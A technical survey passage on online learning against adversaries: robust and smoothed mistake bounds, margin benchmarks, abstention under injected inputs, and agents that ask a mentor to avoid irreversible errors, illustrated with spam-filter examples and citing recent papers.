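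At least half the total weight was on the wrong side, so each success shrinks the total to at most (1 + η)/2 of its previous value. The weight of the best classifier is at least η^B, where B is its total robust loss. With N classifiers and M successful attacks, η^B ≤ N((1 + η)/2)^M, and therefore

M ≤ (B ln(1/η) + ln N) / ln(2/(1 + η)).

With η = ½ and the 1,024 thresholds, the attacker succeeds at most 2.41B + 24 times. If the best rule is vulnerable on 1% of 10,000 messages (B = 100), the attacker succeeds at most 265 times. Once the best rule is vulnerable on about 41.5% of the messages, the bound exceeds the number of messages, so it no longer limits the attacker.

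As in the ordinary game, the learner needs labels. Algorithms that update only after a mistake don't need labels for the messages they classified correctly, but the operator must still find every harmful message the filter let through. Ashkezari's learner also needs the clean input, and a spam message has no clean original to show the filter. Ashkezari asks whether the learner could manage with less information. If the Littlestone dimension is finite, it can, because the cap on successful attacks requires only the altered input and its label. The question is harder for classes where only L is finite.

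Computing the predictions is another obstacle. Littlestone's algorithm must compare the dimensions of two sets of classifiers in every round. Manurangsi and Rubinstein found in *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* that this dimension is hard even to approximate. Ashkezari's learner must also consider every clean input that the attacker could have changed into z. If a spammer may have added 20 words to a message that now has 200, there are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose which 20 to remove.

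Other learners avoid computing the Littlestone dimension. According to *An Exponential Deterministic–Randomized Gap in ERM-Oracle Complexity for Thresholds* (2026), some need only a routine that returns a classifier consistent with the examples so far, or the one with the fewest errors on them, and their mistake bounds still depend only on that dimension. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) extends this approach to the agnostic setting, using weak consistency queries. Such a learner can replace Littlestone's algorithm against an unknown attacker, because any online learner's mistake bound also caps the number of successful attacks against it.

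## Attackers with limited choice of inputs, and easier benchmarks

The mistake bounds so far don't help with classes of infinite Littlestone dimension, such as thresholds on real-valued scores, unless the perturbation sets are coarse. But to attack real thresholds, the adversary has to hit the middle of an interval that is narrower than 10⁻¹⁵ after 50 rounds. Theorists have found two ways to exploit this need for precision. One is to assume that the attacker can't aim so exactly. The other is to compare the learner with a weaker benchmark, a classifier that is also counted as wrong on inputs very close to its own boundary.

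### An attacker who cannot aim exactly

Rakhlin and colleagues proposed in 2011 that random noise should perturb the adversary's inputs, with real thresholds as their motivating example. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) settled the question this left open. In each round of its game, the adversary chooses a probability distribution, and the input is drawn at random from it. The distribution's density can be at most 1/σ times that of a fixed base measure at any point. For scores between 0 and 1, the base measure can be the uniform distribution. With σ = 1, every score is then a uniform random draw. With σ = 0.01, the adversary can pick any 1% of the scores, as a single interval or thousands of smaller ones, and the input is drawn uniformly from those. Every permitted distribution is a mixture of such choices. The adversary is adaptive,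 knows the learner's algorithm and can still choose any label.

For thresholds in the realizable setting, the true threshold lies in an interval between the highest score revealed as harmless and the lowest revealed as harmful. The learner can err only on a score inside this interval. If the interval has length l, then under the density limit a score falls there with probability at most l/σ. If the learner puts its own threshold at the midpoint, each mistake at least halves the interval, so after M mistakes l is at most 2^(−M).

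With σ = 0.01 and a million rounds, 27 mistakes reduce l/σ to less than one in a million. The learner can then expect less than one further mistake in the remaining rounds, so its expected total is at most 28. Against an unrestricted adversary, the total could be a million. If the adversary can choose inputs more precisely, with σ = 10⁻⁶, this bound rises only to 41.

The choice of learner still matters. Suppose the learner always uses the lowest threshold that fits the examples so far. The adversary takes an interval of width 0.00014 just above the highest harmless score so far, and fills the rest of its 1% with lower scores, which the learner already classifies correctly. About 1.4% of the draws land in the interval. Each time, the learner flags the input, the adversary declares it harmless, and the threshold rises by half the interval's width on average. Over the million rounds, the adversary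 can force about 14,000 mistakes. In general, it can force this learner to make on the order of √(T/σ) mistakes, while the midpoint learner makes about log₂(T/σ).

### From thresholds to every VC class

For any class of VC dimension d, Haghtalab and colleagues give a learner with expected regret of order

√(T d ln(T/(dσ))) + d ln(T/(dσ)),

up to a doubly logarithmic factor, and they show that for some classes no learner can do much better. The Littlestone dimension has dropped out.

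The learner runs Hedge on a cover, which is a finite set of classifiers such that every member of H disagrees with one of them on at most a fraction ε of the base measure. A class of VC dimension d has a cover with at most (41/ε)^d members. For thresholds, with σ = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, the multiples of 10⁻⁶ from 0 to 1 are a fine enough cover. Hedge on these 1,000,001 experts has a regret of at most 263.

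That figure is relative to the best threshold that is a multiple of 10⁻⁶. The best real threshold may do better, but only on scores that share its cell of width 10⁻⁶. A given score falls in a given cell with probability at most 10⁻⁴, so a cell fixed in advance receives at most one score on average. The best threshold is chosen in hindsight, however, so the bound has to cover the fullest cell, and an adaptive adversary can try to put many scores in one cell. Whatever the adversary does, the chance that a particular cell receives ten or more scores is less than 1/10!, and the chance that any of the million cells does is below 0.28. The total expected regret is less than 273.

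Counting cells works for thresholds, but other classes have infinitely many overlapping regions of disagreement. The usual proof that no region receives too many inputs assumes that the inputs are independent, and an adaptive adversary's inputs are not. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) found that extending the standard argument to adaptive adversaries gives only a trivial bound of order T.

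Haghtalab and colleagues get around this with a coupling, a way of generating the adversary's inputs alongside independent ones. Suppose the adversary wants its next input drawn uniformly from a set S that makes up a fraction σ of the input space. The coupling first draws k inputs uniformly from the whole space, independently of S, and then picks one at random from those that landed in S. If none did, it draws a fresh input from S. The chosen input has exactly the distribution the adversary wanted, and it is one of the k uniform draws with probability at least 1 − (1 − σ)^k. For σ = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, k = 1,375 is enough to give a 99% chance that all the adversary's inputs are among 13.75 million independent uniform ones. VC theory limits how many of the 13.75 million fall in any region. The same limit holds for the adversary's 10,000 when they are all among the 13.75 million, because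 a region can't contain more of the 10,000 than of the full set.

### Which restrictions are enough

In *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025) consider restrictions beyond a density limit. They let the adversary choose from an arbitrary family P of distributions and ask when some learner's average regret tends to zero. This setting includes the ordinary game, where P contains every distribution, and independent random data, where P contains just one.

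Restricting each distribution separately is not enough. Suppose P contains the uniform distribution on every interval, however short. Each of these distributions has a bounded density, but no single bound covers them all, so the adversary can repeat the midpoint attack with ever shorter intervals instead of points.

Blanchard and Kpotufe's condition for adaptive adversaries is based on how many more rounds the adversary can make hard to predict. For a given tolerance ε, a set of labelled examples has level 0 if some classifier in H fits it. It has level k if some distribution in P gives probability at least ε to the inputs that, added with either label, leave a set of level k − 1. They prove that learning is possible exactly when, for every ε, the levels stop at some finite k(ε). The learner predicts the label that would leave the examples at the higher level, much as Littlestone's algorithm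 does. If P contains every distribution, k(ε) is the Littlestone dimension. For a σ-smooth adversary, k(ε) is at most of order d log(d/(σε)). With the best choice of ε, the regret is at most of order εT + √(k(ε) T log T), which matches the bound for smooth adversaries up to logarithmic factors.

Against oblivious adversaries, a class of finite VC dimension can be learned exactly when, for every ε, there is a limit on the depth of trees of the following kind. Each node holds a distribution from P, or a mixture of several, and each branch holds a classifier. The two classifiers just below a node must disagree with probability at least ε under the node's distribution. Any classifier further down must agree with whichever of those two is on its path, except with probability at most ε/3 under the same distribution.

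The two conditions are not equivalent, even for classes of VC dimension 1. Let the inputs be finite lists of real numbers, and let each classifier flag the opening segments of one infinite list. In each round the adversary names a finite list, and a uniformly random number is appended to it. An adaptive adversary can choose each label by a coin toss and always name the longest list it has so far labeled harmful. Some classifier in the class then agrees with every label, but the learner errs half the time. An oblivious adversary has to name its lists before any random numbers are drawn. For any infinite list fixed in advance, the extended lists will almost surely not be opening segments of it, so a learner that flags nothing does as well as any classifier in the class.

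For thresholds, the two kinds of adversary are equally hard. The condition for learning against either is that there is a base measure μ and a function ρ, with ρ(u) tending to 0 as u does, such that every distribution in P gives each interval B a probability of at most ρ(μ(B)). The density limit is the case ρ(u) = u/σ. An adversary that may give an interval of length l a probability of up to √l violates every density limit, because it can make the density infinite at a point of its choice. The midpoint learner still makes at most 41 expected mistakes against it in a million rounds. The same condition applies to linear classifiers, with strips between parallel planes in place of intervals, and to anything that reduces to a linear classifier, such as the last layer of a neural network.

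Blanchard and Kpotufe also found that for linear classifiers the learner doesn't need to know P. In the realizable setting, each label has a region where all the classifiers not yet ruled out agree on it, and the learner predicts the label of the nearer region. On a line this is the midpoint rule. The same learner succeeds against every family that any learner can handle, though how quickly depends on the family.

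### A rival with a handicap

Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*, leave the attacker free to send any input and weaken the benchmark. As in Ashkezari's agnostic game, the learner competes with the smallest total robust loss of any classifier h in H. The perturbation set is now the ball of radius γ around x_t, the input that the learner sees in round t, so nobody has to reveal a clean original. Let N be the number of balls of radius γ needed to cover the input space, and d the VC dimension of H. The theorem states that for every sequence of inputs and labels

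expected mistakes − benchmark ≤ √(T d ln(eN/d)).

For some classes, no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor, apart from a change from γ to 2γ in the covering number.

The proof is short. The learner fixes the N centres in advance and replaces each input x_t with a centre at most γ away. A class of VC dimension d has at most (eN/d)^d labellings of N points, and the learner runs Hedge with these labellings as its experts. If h labels the whole ball around x_t correctly, it also labels the centre that replaces x_t correctly, because that centre is in the ball. The expert that labels the centres as h does therefore never has more errors than h has under the benchmark.

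For scores between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.01, every score is within γ of one of the 50 centres 0.01, 0.03, and so on up to 0.99. Thresholds can label these centres in 51 ways. Over 10,000 rounds, the theorem bounds the regret by 222, and Hedge's bound for 51 experts is 141. If some threshold labels every score the attacker sends correctly and is more than 0.01 away from all of them, the benchmark is zero, and halving on the 51 labellings makes at most five mistakes. Reducing γ to 0.0001 increases the number of centres to 5,000 but raises Hedge's bound only from 141 to 207. The learner doesn't have to choose γ, since it can run many values at once with a small additional regret.

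But the midpoint attack still works just as well. After six rounds, every score the attacker sends is within 0.01 of the true threshold, so the benchmark counts an error against the true threshold each time. If the attacker chooses labels by coin toss, the learner errs in half the rounds, and so does the best threshold under this benchmark. The theorem should reassure a defender only if most of the traffic is not close to the boundary of some good classifier.

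Montasser and colleagues also study a milder handicap, in which h counts as correct if it correctly labels slightly more than half of the random Gaussian perturbations of the input. For linear classifiers through the origin, this is again equivalent to requiring a margin. For example, requiring 58% correct under noise of standard deviation 0.05 means requiring a margin of about 0.01. Linear classifiers in n dimensions also have a bound of order √(T n ln(1/γ)), which is better than the general theorem's bound, which has n² under the root.

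### People who type

An attacker who can type any string still obeys a density limit, but only in the trivial sense that every attacker does when the set of inputs is finite. There are 10⁸⁰ messages of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, so even an attacker who picks one exact message obeys the limit with σ = 10⁻⁸⁰. The regret bound depends on σ only through ln(1/σ), which is about 184 here, so it is not quite vacuous. For linear filters with 10,000 word weights, however, the bound exceeds the number of rounds at T = 10⁶, and even after 100 million messages it allows a regret of about 14% of them, ignoring constant factors. This is the finite-precision argument from the earlier sections in another form, and it doesn't assume any weakness in the attacker.

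Some attackers are more limited than this. A spammer may use a program to generate a thousand random variants, test them and send the one that works best. Selecting from a thousand draws can raise the density at any point by at most a factor of a thousand, which adds only about 7 to ln(1/σ). If the program's own output is reasonably spread out, such a spammer fits the theory well. The guarantee no longer holds if the spammer writes a message that the program would never have produced. Haghtalab and colleagues have a different source of randomness in mind, small measurement errors. An attacker who must show a printed picture to a camera probably faces such errors.

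A defender can also supply the noise. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 to a score between 0 and 1 keeps the density below 40, no matter how precisely the attacker chooses the score. Montasser and colleagues show that the smoothed theory then gives a regret bound against the classifier with the lowest average error on noisy inputs. But the logarithm of the density grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, from 3.7 for one score to about 11,300 for a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values, and it multiplies T d under the square root in the regret bound. There is also no obvious way to add Gaussian noise to a sentence.

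The margin assumption is even less suitable for an attacker who types messages. An attacker who edits a message until the filter passes it will often stop at a message one word away from being flagged, which leaves no margin with respect to the current filter. There may be no margin with respect to the true labels either, since a bank's notice and a fraudulent copy can differ in a single link. Even when there is a margin, it helps the learner very little on text. If distance is the number of replaced words and γ = 2, a cover of the 20-word messages still needs at least 5 × 10⁶⁹ centres. The logarithm of that number is 160, compared with 184 for no margin.

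### What the learners cost to run

Running Hedge on a cover takes too long for most classes. According to *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022), its running time is polynomial in σ^(−d), which is 10²⁰⁰ when σ = 0.01 and d = 100. Researchers have therefore looked for learners that need only a routine for empirical risk minimisation. Such a routine finds the classifier with the fewest errors on a given set of examples, which ordinary training does approximately.

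*Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) proves that no learner of this kind can guarantee a regret below T/200 for all classes of up to 1/σ classifiers unless its total running time is at least of order 1/√σ, up to logarithmic factors. The regret of an efficient learner must grow as a power of 1/σ, whereas with unlimited computation it depends only on the logarithm of 1/σ. The method in *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* achieves a regret of √(dT/√σ) for classifiers with two labels. At σ = 0.01 the extra factor under the root is 10, which is tolerable. For the typist with σ = 10⁻⁸⁰ it is 10⁴⁰, so this bound lacks even the weak guarantee that the logarithmic bound gave.

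Most of these learners also need samples from the base measure, which a defender seldom knows. *On the Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization with Smoothed Data* (2024) showed that empirical risk minimisation works without such samples if some classifier in the class fits the labels. The patching learner uses this method, and its 14,000 mistakes are of the order that the guarantee allows. In the agnostic setting, empirical risk minimisation fails, as does every deterministic learner.

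Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, fix this with random noise. Before each round, their learner attaches a fresh Gaussian random number to every past example, which tilts the fit at that example towards one label or the other, and then minimises once. If the same message has arrived t times, the combined noise has a standard deviation of √t. This makes the prediction nearly a coin toss when the two labels are almost tied, but has little effect when one is well ahead. The learner doesn't need to know the base measure, σ or T, and its regret is of order d√(T/σ), up to logarithmic factors. With an unknown base measure, no learner can improve on the dependence on T and σ. For thresholds, with σ = 0.01 and a million rounds, the bound is about 10,000 extra mistakes, or 1% of rounds. For a class of VC dimension 100,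 it is a million, the same as the number of rounds, so the guarantee is uninformative until the game has run much longer.

Far fewer efficient algorithms are known for the benchmark with a margin. Montasser and colleagues also run Hedge on a cover, and leave faster versions to future work. Efficient methods exist for linear classifiers when one of them makes no errors at the required margin. Without that assumption, the best known algorithms take time exponential in 1/γ, even on independent random data. Montasser and colleagues take this as a sign that efficient online learners may not exist.

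## Learners that may abstain or ask for help

Every learner so far has had to answer in every round. The midpoint attack on real-valued thresholds exploits this by each time sending a message whose score the surviving thresholds classify differently, so any answer may be wrong. A filter that may abstain can pass such a message to a person or a slower check. But a filter that abstains on everything makes no mistakes and is still useless, so the theory has to penalize abstaining.

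### Charging only for abstentions on clean inputs

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, charge the learner for abstaining on ordinary traffic and let it abstain on the attacker's inputs for free. In their injection model, the adversary first fixes a distribution of clean inputs and a classifier in H that supplies the correct labels. Each round then has four steps:

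1. The adversary decides whether to inject an input.
2. If it does, it picks any input it likes. If not, chance draws one from the clean distribution.
3. The learner, who isn't told which of these happened, predicts a label or abstains.
4. The learner sees the correct label.

The learner's loss increases by 1 for each wrong prediction, on a clean or injected input, and by 1 for each abstention on a clean input. The adversary may inject any number of inputs.

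The labels are correct even on injected inputs, so the setting is realizable. For a spam filter, this means that some classifier in H labels all the mail correctly, including disguised spam. Injected inputs also join the data the learner uses for later predictions, so the model covers poisoning, but only with correctly labelled examples.

Let H contain every threshold on scores between 0 and 1. The thresholds that fit the labels revealed so far disagree only on scores between the highest score labeled harmless and the lowest score labeled harmful. The learner abstains on scores in this interval and otherwise predicts the label that these thresholds agree on. It never predicts a wrong label, because the true threshold always fits the revealed labels.

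It also rarely abstains on clean mail. As with purely random scores, the k-th clean score can fall inside the interval only if it is the nearest to the true threshold on its own side among the k clean scores so far, which has probability at most 2/k. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected number of wrongful abstentions is at most

2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000) ≈ 19.6.

Injected scores can only narrow the interval. An adaptive adversary can use past clean scores to decide when the next clean score arrives, but it can't influence its value, and the argument depends only on the values.

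### Why richer classes are harder

Abstaining wherever the consistent classifiers disagree fails for classes only slightly richer than thresholds. Suppose H contains every rule that flags the scores in one interval and passes the rest, and all mail so far has been harmless. Any new score might lie in a tiny harmful interval that the earlier scores missed, so the consistent rules disagree about it. If harmful mail is very rare, the learner abstains on almost everything indefinitely.

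The star number of a class measures how exposed it is to this problem. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which some classifier in H can be paired, for each input in the set, with another classifier in H that disagrees with it on that input and no other in the set. The star number is 2 for thresholds and infinite for intervals. Goel and colleagues cite a general result that a learner that never errs can make its abstention rate on random data tend to zero for every distribution only if the star number is finite.

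For intervals, then, the learner has to risk some errors, and it should risk them where an error would teach it a lot. Suppose it treats both ends of the scale as harmless. For each new score, it looks at the nearest earlier score on each side. If their labels match, it predicts that label, and otherwise it abstains. It can err only when the new score is harmful and both of these neighbours are harmless. This happens at most once, because after that the learner knows a point inside the harmful interval and only has to find the interval's two ends. Finding each end is a threshold problem, so the k-th clean score causes an abstention with probability at most 4/k. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner wrongly abstains fewer than 40 times on average. If the harmful scores form up to d separate intervals, the same rule makes at most d errors.

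### When the learner knows the clean distribution

For other classes, Goel and colleagues measure the learner's remaining uncertainty. Let V be the set of classifiers the learner has not ruled out, and let ρ_k(V) be the probability that the classifiers in V can label k fresh clean inputs in all 2^k ways. For k = 1, this is the probability that they disagree about a clean input. If H has VC dimension d, ρ_k(V) is zero for every k above d.

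Their learner works with one value of k at a time, starting at d. For each possible label of the new input, it calculates what ρ_k would become if that label were correct. If both values would be at least 60% of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that leaves ρ_k larger, so an error reduces ρ_k by at least 40%. When ρ_k falls to T^(−k), the learner moves on to k − 1. It makes at most about d² ln T errors, and its expected number of wrongful abstentions is at most 6d.

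Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved the first figure by combining all values of k in a single sum,

Θ(V) = 1 + βρ_1(V) + β²ρ_2(V) + … + β^d ρ_d(V),

where β is a parameter that the defender chooses. Their learner abstains if both labels would leave more than three quarters of Θ, and otherwise predicts the label that leaves more. The sum starts at (1 + β)^d or less and never falls below 1. Since each error removes at least a quarter of it, the number of errors is at most

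d ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3).

Clean inputs rarely cause abstentions. If V could still label some k inputs in every way after either label for x, then V can label those k inputs and x together in every way. Only such sets of k + 1 inputs allow the values of Θ left after the two labels to add up to more than Θ, so both labels can leave a large part of Θ only if x belongs to unusually many of these sets. For a random clean x, the sets add at most Θ/β to the sum on average. An abstention requires them to add more than Θ/2, which happens with probability at most 2/β. Over T rounds, the expected number of wrongful abstentions is at most 2T/β.

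When β = T, that is two for any d. For d = 100 and a million rounds, the learner makes at most 4,802 errors, compared with an earlier bound of about 138,000.

For thresholds, Θ is 1 + βw, where w is the share of clean mail with scores in the undecided interval. With β = T, the learner can abstain only once w is below 1/T. Before that, it predicts the label that, if correct, would leave the larger share undecided, so each error at least halves w. Over 10,000 rounds it makes at most 15 errors and at most one wrongful abstention on average, while the learner that abstains throughout the interval makes no errors and up to 20 wrongful abstentions. A defender who knows the clean distribution can choose between the two based on which kind of failure does more harm.

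Few defenders know that much. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) point out that estimating the necessary probabilities by plain sampling would take a number of clean samples exponential in d.

### When the clean distribution is unknown

Past traffic is a poor substitute, because the attacker wrote some of it. A defender might remove each past message in turn, check whether the others determine its label, and use the share of undetermined labels to estimate ρ_1. Blanchard and colleagues show that an attacker can defeat this estimate by injecting the same message a thousand times. The copies determine one another's labels, so the estimate falls almost to zero, even though the copies after the first add no information.

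Edelman and Goel proved that, even for some classes of VC dimension 1, a learner that doesn't know the distribution must do worse than one that does. In their example, the messages are the nodes of a tree, and the harmful ones form a single path from the root to a leaf. With 10,000 rounds, each node has 100 children, and the rounds are divided into 100 blocks of 100. The messages in the first block are drawn at random from the root's children, exactly one of which is harmful. Those in the second block are drawn at random from the children of that harmful node, and so on down the path. The adversary picks one block at random to be the clean traffic and injects the other 99.

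The learner can't tell from the messages which block is clean, so each abstention adds 1/100 to its expected loss. If it instead predicts "harmless" for a message it hasn't seen before, it errs with probability at least 1/100, because the message may be the harmful child. Predicting "harmful" is even riskier. In an average block, the learner receives about 43 new messages while it doesn't yet know which one is harmful. Over 100 blocks, its expected loss is therefore at least about 43, whatever it does. In general, the loss is of order √T. A learner that knew the clean distribution could recognise the other 99 blocks and abstain on them without penalty.

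Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, proved a trade-off between errors and wrongful abstentions. For every α between 0 and 1, some adversary forces at least T^α/32 expected errors or at least T^(1−α)/2 expected wrongful abstentions over T rounds. For example, if a learner averages no more than three errors over a million rounds, an adversary can force it to average about 5,000 wrongful abstentions. This bound applies to the worst classes of VC dimension 1. The threshold learner does far better without needing to know the distribution. Goel and colleagues had already found a learner that matches the trade-off for every class of VC dimension 1, up to a logarithmic factor.

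Yu and Blanchard also gave the first learner that works for every class of finite VC dimension d. It builds predictors from many candidate subsets of the past data, at least one of which contains only clean inputs, and combines their predictions. Against an oblivious adversary, it makes at most order T^(3α) errors and d²T^(1−α) wrongful abstentions, up to logarithmic factors, for any α up to 1/3. Setting α = 1/4 balances the two, so both grow like T^(3/4), well above the lower bound of √T. For straight-line boundaries in the plane, Edelman and Goel achieved T^(2/3).

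### Closing the gap

Blanchard and colleagues closed the gap for oblivious adversaries with a learner that looks for open sets of past examples instead of estimating the clean distribution. A set is open if, for every way of relabelling its members, some classifier in H fits the new labels together with the true labels of all other examples. The learner gives each open set of size k a weight of β^k, where β is now small, and adds up the weights, including 1 for the empty set. It then applies the same three-quarters rule to this total.

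With intervals, for example, after n harmless scores and no harmful ones, each score is open on its own and so is each pair of neighbours, which makes the total 1 + nβ + (n − 1)β². If the next score fell between two earlier ones and turned out to be harmful, it would settle most of the other labels and leave a total of 1 + 3β + 3β². With β = 0.01, this is less than three quarters of the current total once n reaches 38. The learner therefore abstains on such scores until then and afterwards predicts "harmless", because an error would teach it enough to be worth the risk. With thresholds, at most two past examples are ever open, so the total stays close to 1 and the learner always abstains in the undecided interval.

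Each new example multiplies the total by at most 1 + β, while each error reduces it by at least a quarter. With β = 0.01, the learner can therefore err in at most about one round in 30. The bound on wrongful abstentions relies on the clean inputs being equally likely to arrive in any order. Any history contains at most about 2d/β examples on which the learner would abstain if they arrived last, so the i-th clean input causes an abstention with probability at most about 2d/(βi).

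The final version of the learner gives older examples more weight, which removes a logarithmic factor. It makes on the order of T^α errors and dT^(1−α) wrongful abstentions, for any α that is at least 0 and less than 1. Blanchard and colleagues proved that for every d, there is a class of VC dimension d on which no learner can improve this trade-off by more than a constant factor. With the best choice of α, errors and wrongful abstentions together total on the order of √(dT). For a linear filter with 10,000 word weights, that is about 10% of a million messages or 1% of 100 million, ignoring constants.

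The same trade-off holds up to a constant factor, plus about d log³ T more abstentions, when the learner sees no label after abstaining, for example because the filter blocks the message and nobody looks at it. Blanchard and colleagues' learner stores every input without its label, and rules out classifiers only when it makes an error. If it stored only the examples with known labels, its own decisions would determine which examples it stored, and the argument about the order of arrival would fail.

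An adaptive adversary causes a similar problem because its injections can depend on earlier clean inputs. Learners that handle such an adversary exist for linear classifiers with p weights, but the bound on their wrongful abstentions has a factor of p⁵, which is 10²⁰ for 10,000 weights. Yu and Blanchard leave open whether every class of finite VC dimension has a learner that succeeds against adaptive adversaries.

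Goldwasser and colleagues studied a batch version of the problem in 2020. As Edelman and Goel describe it, the learner receives labelled examples from a clean distribution and the full set of unlabelled test inputs, which an adversary may have chosen, before choosing which of them to predict on. It must make few errors on the inputs it selects and reject few inputs from the clean distribution. In the injection model, by contrast, the past data are contaminated and the inputs arrive one at a time.

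### Errors that cannot be undone

These bounds, like regret bounds, treat all errors as equally costly and allow some to happen. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that online training can reduce the mismatch between a system's training inputs and those it meets in use, but that single errors could still occur because online training gives only an average-case regret bound.

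The agenda refers to a distinction that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano drew in 2021. In a low-stakes setting, a small number of errors matters little, so regret is a sensible measure because it tracks average performance. In a high-stakes setting, a single error could cause large-scale harm. Hedge's bound for 1,024 experts allows 1,862 extra mistakes over a million rounds. If each had one chance in a thousand of causing irreparable harm, the chance of such harm would be 84%.

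AISI asks whether a system could apply methods like online training to candidate actions before committing to one. It also asks whether the system could abstain on unsafe or uncertain items without depriving its overseers of too much information, since abstaining removes the hardest cases from the training data. Blanchard and colleagues answer a narrow version of the second question with their result on hidden labels. In their model, the missing labels worsen the learner's performance by little more than a constant factor.

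### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, changed the objective itself. In each round, an agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm. The probability of getting through all T rounds is the product of the payoffs, and the regret is

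regret = product of the mentor's payoffs − product of the agent's payoffs.

The agent succeeds if both this total and the share of rounds in which it asks for help tend to zero as T grows. Ordinary online learning only requires the average regret per round to tend to zero. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in practice people learn whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It can therefore learn only from the mentor.

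The agent needs some link between inputs to learn anything about those it hasn't asked about. Plaut and colleagues represent inputs as points in n-dimensional space and assume local generalization, which means that if the agent copies what the mentor did on an input at distance r from the current one, the payoff is at most Lr lower than if it had asked, for some constant L.

This assumption is not enough. Suppose the line from 0 to 1 is divided into 10,000 sections, the safe one of two actions is chosen independently at random in each, and the wrong action is riskiest in the middle of a section. With L = 1, the wrong action causes a catastrophe with an average probability of only 0.0025%. Over a million random inputs, an agent that asks 1,000 times learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess on at least about 900,000 inputs and gets about half of them wrong. Its chance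 of avoiding catastrophe on every input is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the regret of any agent whose share of queries tends to zero approaches 1, the largest possible value.

The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of finite Littlestone dimension, or of finite VC dimension when the adversary is smoothed. The agent runs Hedge on a finite set of policies that approximates the class. It asks the mentor in a small random share of rounds and updates Hedge's weights only in those rounds. In the other rounds, Hedge proposes an action, and the agent takes it only if the mentor has already chosen the same action on an input within a small distance r. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. Hedge limits the number of wrong actions, and the distance rule limits the added risk of each one to Lr.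 As T grows, the agent can shrink r fast enough that the total risk tends to zero.

The regret and the fraction of rounds in which the agent asks for help both fall slowly as the game gets longer. For T rounds and n-dimensional inputs, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), leaving out logarithms, constants and factors that depend on the class and the inputs. With a million rounds and one-dimensional inputs, this gives a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 queries. With ten dimensions, the regret is 0.52 and the number of queries is 720,000, and the game would have to last 10⁴² rounds before the agent asked in only 10% of them. The theorem shows that an agent can become both safe and self-sufficient under these assumptions, but a filter with hundreds of features would have to ask for help in almost every round.

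The agent is also only as safe as its mentor. A mentor who avoids catastrophe with probability 99.999% in each round has about one chance in 22,000 of getting through a million rounds without one. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to actions with lasting effects. Many definitions of regret compare an agent with the best policy in the situations it reached. Under these definitions, an agent that has wrecked its car has no further regret, because nothing it does afterwards makes a difference. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and makes their own choices from there. Under similar assumptions, it proves that both the regret and the number of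 queries grow more slowly than T. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) studies an agent that uses Bayesian uncertainty to decide when to hand over control, and proves a bound on its regret relative to the best available mentor. The agent relies on a universal prior, and the paper leaves computable approximations to future work.

### Flooding the reviewer

Not penalizing abstentions on injected inputs makes sense in Blanchard and colleagues' example of a processor that guesses which branch of a program will run next, because a processor that abstains waits for the answer. But when abstentions go to a person, each injected input the learner abstains on takes up that person's time, and the attacker can send as many as it likes.

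With the 1,024 integer thresholds, the attacker can send the same harmless scores 1, 2, 3, ... that defeated the patching learner. The remaining rules disagree about each one, so a learner that always abstains under disagreement sends 1,023 messages for review. With real-valued scores, the attacker never runs out of such messages. If the attacker injects half of 10,000 messages this way, the reviewer may have to read all 5,000 injected messages to clear fewer than 20 clean ones.

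Penalizing the learner for every abstention would account for the work of reviewing, but the total penalty could again grow in proportion to the number of injected inputs. Under the midpoint attack with random labels, the learner errs half the time if it predicts and incurs the review penalty if it abstains. Yu and Blanchard consider unpenalized abstentions essentially necessary for any meaningful guarantee when a large share of the data may be corrupted. The operator therefore has to limit the number of injected inputs by other means, such as restricting how many messages one sender can submit.

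Plaut and colleagues count every query, whoever caused it, but an attacker can still increase the number. The agent asks the mentor for help whenever an input is far from all earlier inputs for which the mentor gave the action the agent now proposes. The bound on queries therefore includes a term proportional to the n-th power of the greatest distance between inputs, where n is the number of input dimensions. In ten dimensions, an attacker who doubles that distance multiplies the term by 1,024.

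*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor, who may be too costly or impractical at scale. The agent starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs and takes no action when an input is so unfamiliar that acting on it could cause an irreparable error. If the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, the agent's expected regret grows more slowly than T, although the bound also depends on how often very unfamiliar inputs arrive. A mail filter built this way would quarantine unfamiliar messages without asking anyone to read them, so a flood of them would not take up reviewers' time. However, equally unfamiliar legitimate messages would stay in quarantine too.

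## Attackers who respond to the classifier they face

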